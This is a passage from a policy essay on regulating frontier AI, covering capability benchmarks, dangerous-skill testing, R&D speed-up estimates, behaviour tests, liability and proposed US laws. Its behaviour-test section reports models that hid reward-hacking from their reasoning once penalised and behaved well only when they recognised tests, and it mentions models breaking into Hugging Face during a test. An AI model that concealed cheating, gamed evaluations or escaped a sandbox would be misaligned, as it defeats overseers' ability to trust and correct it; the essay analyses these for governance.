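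METR's figures come mostly from tidy software tasks that a computer can grade. METR used the same method on tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. The November update also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

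In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how he converted capability-index scores into horizons. But we would expect a gap in this direction because, as METR has warned, real work is messier than its test tasks. A limit expressed in hours would therefore need to name the tasks, and a model could be far more or less capable at anything else.

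### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers also test for dangerous skills, mainly helping someone make a biological weapon and breaking into computers. For biology, they ask models about laboratory work and run trials that compare people with and without a model's help. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards. The trial's score is still a proxy for real danger, because someone who writes a good plan may fail in the laboratory.

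Cyber tests can be closer to the harm than tests that depend on an expert's opinion of a plan, because a tester can set up a practice system with a known weakness and see whether the model breaks in.

A model's test scores depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on fixing real software bugs. The model fixed about 33% of them with a simple *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. With the best public scaffold it reached 62.2%, because such scaffolds typically use more computing and instructions written for that benchmark. If a law set a ceiling of 50% on this test, the same model would be legal when tested with the simple scaffold and illegal when tested with the best public one.

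A low score shows only that the testers, with their tools and budget, could not get more out of the model, and people who use it later may do better. A company selling a model usually wants high benchmark scores, but a limit on hacking skill would give it a reason to test half-heartedly, since that lowers the score without changing the model. Lawmakers could require a minimum testing effort, use outside testers and set the limit low enough to allow for later improvement. For instance, if better tools might double a score, a rule meant to keep a skill below 60% should stop models that reach 30% in the test.

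Testers also have to remove some safeguards, because they can't learn whether a model could attack a practice network if it refuses to try. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind, so anyone measuring dangerous skills needs to isolate the models very well.

### Predicting abilities from training

Developers can run these tests only once a model exists, and by then someone could steal it. A limit on a dangerous skill would be safer if developers could predict from their training plans whether a model would exceed it. Pretraining loss falls fairly predictably as training compute grows, but scores on particular tests don't change as predictably.

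Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced much of the problem to the scoring. A benchmark marks an answer right if the model gives it a higher probability than the listed alternatives. Here is an invented example for one question:

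| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.10 | 0.08 | Right |
| Larger | 0.30 | 0.35 | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% rather than 10%, so its loss on that answer falls from 2.30 to 1.20. But it now gets the question wrong, because it gives one wrong answer an even higher probability. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a developer would also have to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every step in converting probabilities into scores weakens the relationship with scale. They think researchers may be able to find regular patterns in how the probabilities of wrong answers change too.

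Their explanation covers multiple-choice tests. Breaking into a network takes a long series of actions, and post-training and scaffolds affect the result, so a forecast has to account for more. Pimpale and colleagues tried six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. Predicting the leading models' benchmark scores directly from training compute gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, then predicted its score from that estimate, with an error of about 8 points. Release date probably worked better than compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods. An error of 8 points is small enough for planning, but a company that expected a new model to score just under a limit would often be wrong.

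### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is already speeding up AI development, because the evidence is inside AI companies.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three measurements and gives the company's own figures for each:

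- how much of its AI research and development AI performs
- how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents on its systems, and intervene
- how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company fears AI will shift from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing what to study. Anthropic included computing power among its metrics because it is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

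None of the three is a speed-up, and activity is hard to convert into speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, a ten-day project takes six days of other work and half a day of coding, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The answer changes if researchers take on more projects that need code, or if AI writes longer code for the same job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and concluded that each researcher's output had more than doubled. This conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

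Asking staff is even less reliable. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts a reported fourfold gain in productivity and guesses that AI made the staff's work about 1.55 times as fast.

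METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from inside, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data, and compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published the assessment on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it.

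| Estimate | What it describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Output of each Anthropic researcher | More than 2 |
| Redwood Research | Effective working speed of Anthropic's staff | About 1.55 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Growth of the capability index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, all developers' models | Growth of the capability index | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

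METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed Anthropic's scores in other reasonable ways. These are ratios of rates, so they depend on the assumption that a point on the index always means the same thing. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the true speed-up is 2, AI alone would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.8.

Anthropic's own policy also sets the level for "dramatic acceleration" at a factor of two. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section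 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

The index data gave an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they could not show whether Anthropic had passed two. A rule based on such a number must cover inconclusive results. If a company must act only when its best estimate reaches two, it can avoid acting by continuing to report 1.97. Requiring it to act once it can no longer rule out two means it will sometimes act too early. This is tolerable for a trigger that requires more testing, but a much bigger problem for a ceiling that stops research.

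### What behaviour tests miss

A very capable model may be safe if it reliably behaves well, so a limit could apply to behaviour instead of capability. Testers put models in situations that give them an incentive to cheat or deceive, and read the chain of thought for signs of intent. Much of this evidence comes from what the model writes, and a company can accidentally make that evidence unreliable.

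*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from a deliberate experiment at OpenAI, in which a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat learned to hide them and went on cheating.

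A legal limit on the misbehaviour that models admit in their written reasoning could have the same effect across the industry. Companies would train their models to meet the limit, and the models would learn to leave the evidence out. A regulator can still use written reasoning to decide what to investigate, but it will remain useful only if nobody rewards a model for concealing its reasoning.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Fable 5.2, the best-behaved model in Kaplan's audits, was also the most aware of being evaluated. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the concern that this awareness weakens alignment tests. A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so.

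Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the figure look more precise without correcting it.

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in real work, it is hard to show that it is safe. By the calculation used earlier for nuclear accidents, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people give the model 10 million tasks a day, that still allows 10,000 failures a day. A model can also be monitored in ordinary use, as a power station's emissions are measured by instruments in its chimney. This gives far more data and involves no separate test for the model to recognise, but it exposes people to any failures that occur.

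### Who would measure, and with what access?

A cloud company can count a customer's training compute without seeing the model. Outsiders need much more to check anything else:

| Measurement | What an outside tester needs |
|---|---|
| Capability index or time horizon | The finished model, including unreleased ones, and the computing to run it |
| Dangerous skills | A version with fewer safeguards, and a secure place to test it |
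| Speed-up of research | Internal scores, training records and interviews with staff |
| Behaviour | The model's full written reasoning, details of its training and records of real use |

Including unreleased models can change estimates of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made one unusually large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

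Anthropic has given METR more access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of the report, including unredacted ones. In September 2026 it said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff were working inside the company with access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Under the announced terms, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

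For the assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could describe this evidence only in general terms. It included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern when the aim is to slow development, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central conclusion.

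The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR did not verify one of the three things Anthropic had chosen to measure in public. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one of the assessors a job, which the assessor declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the assessor's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

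A legal limit on AI would need evaluators whom developers cannot turn away, just as banks cannot turn away their examiners. One solution would be to give a government agency the full evidence and the public a redacted version, which would protect trade secrets while letting a body with legal powers check the conclusion. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Commission would still need people able to carry out the evaluations, and METR says it gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for such models.

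## What do outcome and use rules for AI look like, and can they be combined with a number?

Lawmakers can regulate what people do with AI, or the damage it causes, instead of using capability scores or counts of operations. The European Union bans some uses, and American states are suing OpenAI over harm to children. Such rules don't fully cover the most advanced models, so several proposals put to the US Congress in 2026 combine them with a number.

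### Rules on uses

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses. For instance, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. On 2 December 2026 the list grew to include "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The new ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

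A compute threshold would miss most of these apps. Stable Diffusion, a popular image model from 2022, took about 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips to train. Even if the chips had never been idle, that would be 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. A use rule applies to such a model regardless of its size.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk", such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Companies that supply AI for these uses must assess the risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).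 The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, so use rules can also be held up until someone works out what to measure.

Under the Act, a language model is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it writes birthday cards. A company that builds a hiring tool knows which rules apply to it, but the company that trained the underlying model often doesn't, because it releases the model before customers have thought of most of its uses. The Act's first draft, from 2021, regulated AI by use, and CSIS writes that the EU then "scrambled" to modify it for generative models. Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, along with the threshold of 10^25 operations.

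Use rules also do little about harm that starts inside a laboratory. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, so there was no customer whose use a law could have restricted. There is also no such customer if someone steals a model before its release, or if a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

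### Paying for harm

Ordinary consumer-protection and injury law already applies to AI companies, whatever the size of their models. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general followed a template from New Mexico's case against Meta. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

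These cases suit liability fairly well by Shavell's conditions. The families know who was hurt and which product the person was using, and OpenAI can afford to pay. A stranger would find it harder to sue. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if the hospital finds out, it usually has to prove that the developer was careless.

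Three proposals in Congress would make such claims easier:

- The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a one-page summary.
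- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to describe the Hugging Face break-in.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposes *strict liability* for the largest developers, who would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a year but, despite every reasonable precaution, does $30 million of damage to strangers each year. The developer owes nothing under an ordinary negligence rule and keeps selling the model, but under strict liability it would lose $10 million a year and so would withdraw it. The proposal would also give victims six years to sue from when they discover the injury. Many owners of leaky homes in New Zealand lost their claims because the time limit ran from the building work.

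Legislators can also use a harm threshold to limit liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also includes safety requirements. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet them by accepting the EU's rules or by giving a federal agency access to its models. Under the bill, a developer could have owed damages for a $900 million accident and nothing for a $1.1 billion one, which would have weakened the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Such protection might still be reasonable if regulators had examined the model thoroughly.

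### Who predicts a billion dollars of damage?

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government could stop a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the threat must be a "foreseeable, imminent risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

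This is a threshold rule on a forecast, though it resembles an outcome rule. The outcome hasn't happened yet, so no instrument can measure it. Suppose evaluators believe a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million, half the $1 billion threshold, but the attack would do ten times the threshold in damage. Whether the government could block the model depends on how likely a harm must be to count as foreseeable and imminent.

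How the damage is added up also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, while a bipartisan federal draft of June 2026 did not. If criminals used a model in 600 separate attacks that each did $2 million of damage, the $1.2 billion total could meet the federal definition but not the state one.

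Under Anthropic's draft, three parties would make or judge the forecast. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to TechSpot, no federal agency other than the Commerce Department could suspend the model.

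Critics objected to each part of this procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that evaluators could certify themselves and that no agency could set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

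Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government that can block any model it calls dangerous could also use that power against companies it dislikes.

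As with California's lower speed limits, the burden of proof may matter more than the number. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer can release it if the government has to show that danger is more likely than not, but not if the developer has to show that the chance of danger is below, say, 5%. Judges have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that chance, so the party with the burden of proof will usually lose.

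### Regulating the company

A law can also place duties on the developer, regardless of which model it is training. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the few large companies at the frontier, which a law might identify by a threshold of yearly spending on AI research, such as $1 billion. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and that many dangers depend on how a company operates, such as how well it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally.

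California's SB 53 partly regulates by company, since it adds a $500 million revenue test to its compute threshold. But the law's main duties did not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though Anthropic is the kind of company the law is meant to cover. A rule based only on the company would have covered all of those models.

Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it, and few companies would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing safety reports. A revenue threshold can still miss a start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* therefore combines a compute threshold of 10^25 operations with a requirement that the company have more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

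The June federal draft had two revenue cutoffs. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a developer needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. Roll Call reports that those above $500 million had to publish a safety framework describing whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk and the thresholds they used to decide. The draft therefore left developers to forecast the risk of their own models.

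Company size has little to do with the danger of any one model. A small company can fine-tune a powerful model that someone else released, and many of the models a large company trains are harmless. A rule on companies suits duties of the whole organisation, such as security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but someone still has to decide which of the company's models to examine closely.

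### One threshold as a ceiling and as a trigger

Some invented figures show why the legal effect of a threshold matters so much. Suppose developers train 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A threshold flags 20 models and misses 3 of the dangerous ones:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Below the threshold | 3 | 177 | 180 |
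| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

If the threshold is a ceiling, the rule stops all 20 models above it, 7 of them dangerous and 13 harmless. If the threshold is a trigger, the regulator examines all 20 and stops only those that fail. Neither rule catches the 3 dangerous models below the threshold.

Examinations are imperfect and cost money. Suppose each costs $2 million, catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones. Stopping a harmless model wastes $50 million. A regulator could also lower the threshold so that it flags 60 models and misses only 1 dangerous one. The averages are:

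| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, 20 flagged | 7 | 13 | $650 million |
| Trigger, 20 flagged | 6.3 | 1.3 | $105 million |
| Ceiling, 60 flagged | 9 | 51 | $2,550 million |
| Trigger, 60 flagged | 8.1 | 5.1 | $375 million |

At the same threshold, the ceiling stops slightly more of the dangerous models than the trigger does. But flagging a safe model by mistake costs much less with the trigger, so the regulator can set its threshold lower. The trigger that flags 60 models stops more of the dangerous ones than the ceiling that flags 20, and it costs $275 million less.

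The lower trigger stops more dangerous models than the higher ceiling only if the examination catches at least 78% of the dangerous models it tests. If models learn to behave well when they recognise a test, the share caught could be much lower. At 50%, the lower trigger would stop only 4.5 dangerous models.

The choice between the ceiling and the trigger also depends on how much damage a dangerous model does. With 60 models flagged, the ceiling stops 0.9 more dangerous models than the trigger and costs $2.175 billion more. The extra cost is worth paying if each dangerous model would do more than about $2.4 billion of damage.

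Finally, a trigger can't stop anything unless someone has the power to act on what the examination finds. California's law has a trigger but doesn't provide that power, because developers report on their own models and no agency can block a release.

### What California's law can find out

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, defends this kind of law as a way to learn. Legislators who act too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

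Singer and colleagues think the law is not enough and that California also needs more people who can evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They also list choices officials still have to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

The argument for learning first is reasonable, but it depends on collecting evidence from the right models. If most of a leading company's models fall below the compute threshold, the state learns only about the few above it. Learning also takes time, which the state may not have. Singer and colleagues themselves describe models that found unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases within a year of the law's passage. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic,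 and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has since joined OpenAI. AI companies have an interest in rules that let them design their own safeguards, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Some state proposals would require more verification. A Massachusetts bill would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Unlike tests before each product launch, evaluations on a fixed schedule could also find dangers in models that a company uses only internally. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that new proposals in California include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

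### Three federal bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

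| | Who tests the models? | What must happen before release? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets standards set by the government, which can block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

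Like the trigger in the example, all three would have a model examined before anyone decides whether to stop it. They differ in who has to act. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so delay or doubt holds up its release. Under the FRONTIER Act, doubt is more likely to lead to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking Senate leaders for standards that the government sets and enforces, which the revised FRONTIER Act does not provide.

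The draft SAFE AI Act also comes closest to combining a number with an outcome rule. Besides the liability clause, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says the bill would add civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

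Limits on growth would be hard to enforce, since METR's data could not show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce but would not cover progress from better methods. The bill would let the agency choose the measure, so officials could change it without a new law, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with chips.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

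Any of these bills would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses an earlier blueprint for testing models before release, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's choice of government evaluators, at least while there are so few companies.

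According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that pairs a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models. A general duty could apply to a developer whose dangerous model fell below every threshold, much as the basic speed law applies to a driver doing 60 in fog. But it would have the same problem as Montana's speed law if nobody told developers what care requires.

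### The case for a fixed ceiling

Some people want a limit that no examination can lift. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to TechSpot, developers who ignore the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

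The best argument for a ceiling is that a regulator can examine a model only once it exists. A sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during testing or escape before testing ends. In the invented example, the lower ceiling was worth its cost if a dangerous model would do more than $2.4 billion of damage, and people who fear human extinction expect far greater damage than that. Regulators with discretion may also give in to pressure when a company has spent billions on a finished model and a rival is about to release its own.

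But a ceiling must limit something measurable, and inspectors cannot measure "superintelligence" during training. Nobody knows what loss or index score would correspond to it either. A compute ceiling would be enforceable at first, but if better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, lawmakers would have to halve the ceiling just as often to keep that ability out of reach. So although a ceiling might prevent a great deal of harm, it is hard to justify any particular level. The argument is most persuasive for a temporary limit near the present frontier, because developers and regulators have experience with the models below it.

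### The case for liability alone

A lawmaker could instead drop the thresholds and make developers pay for any damage they cause. Companies know their models better than officials do, and they can change precautions the day they discover a new danger. Courts would spend nothing on the 190 harmless models in the example. The usual worry about liability, that a company cannot pay, is also smaller for AI than for oil drilling. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, more than 20 times what the Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP.

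Liability gives a large company enough reason to prevent a $1 billion accident, but not the disasters that most worry AI researchers. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.3 trillion, so its own expected loss is $13 billion. It would refuse a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution is worth five times its cost. A smaller developer has less to lose, so the most it would spend on precautions is much lower. And if a disaster killed enough people, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

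Courts also need some way of judging whether a developer was careful. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes liability for severe harm as what gives other duties consequences, but finds that the blueprint states it only as a principle, without a workable standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. It argues that without agreed standards, courts face more uncertainty in deciding who is liable. Strict liability would make the developer's care irrelevant, but a victim would still have to prove which model did the damage, and that evidence is usually in the developer's own logs. Even the Future of Life Institute, which proposes strict liability, would add it to existing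 claims and agency powers rather than replace them.
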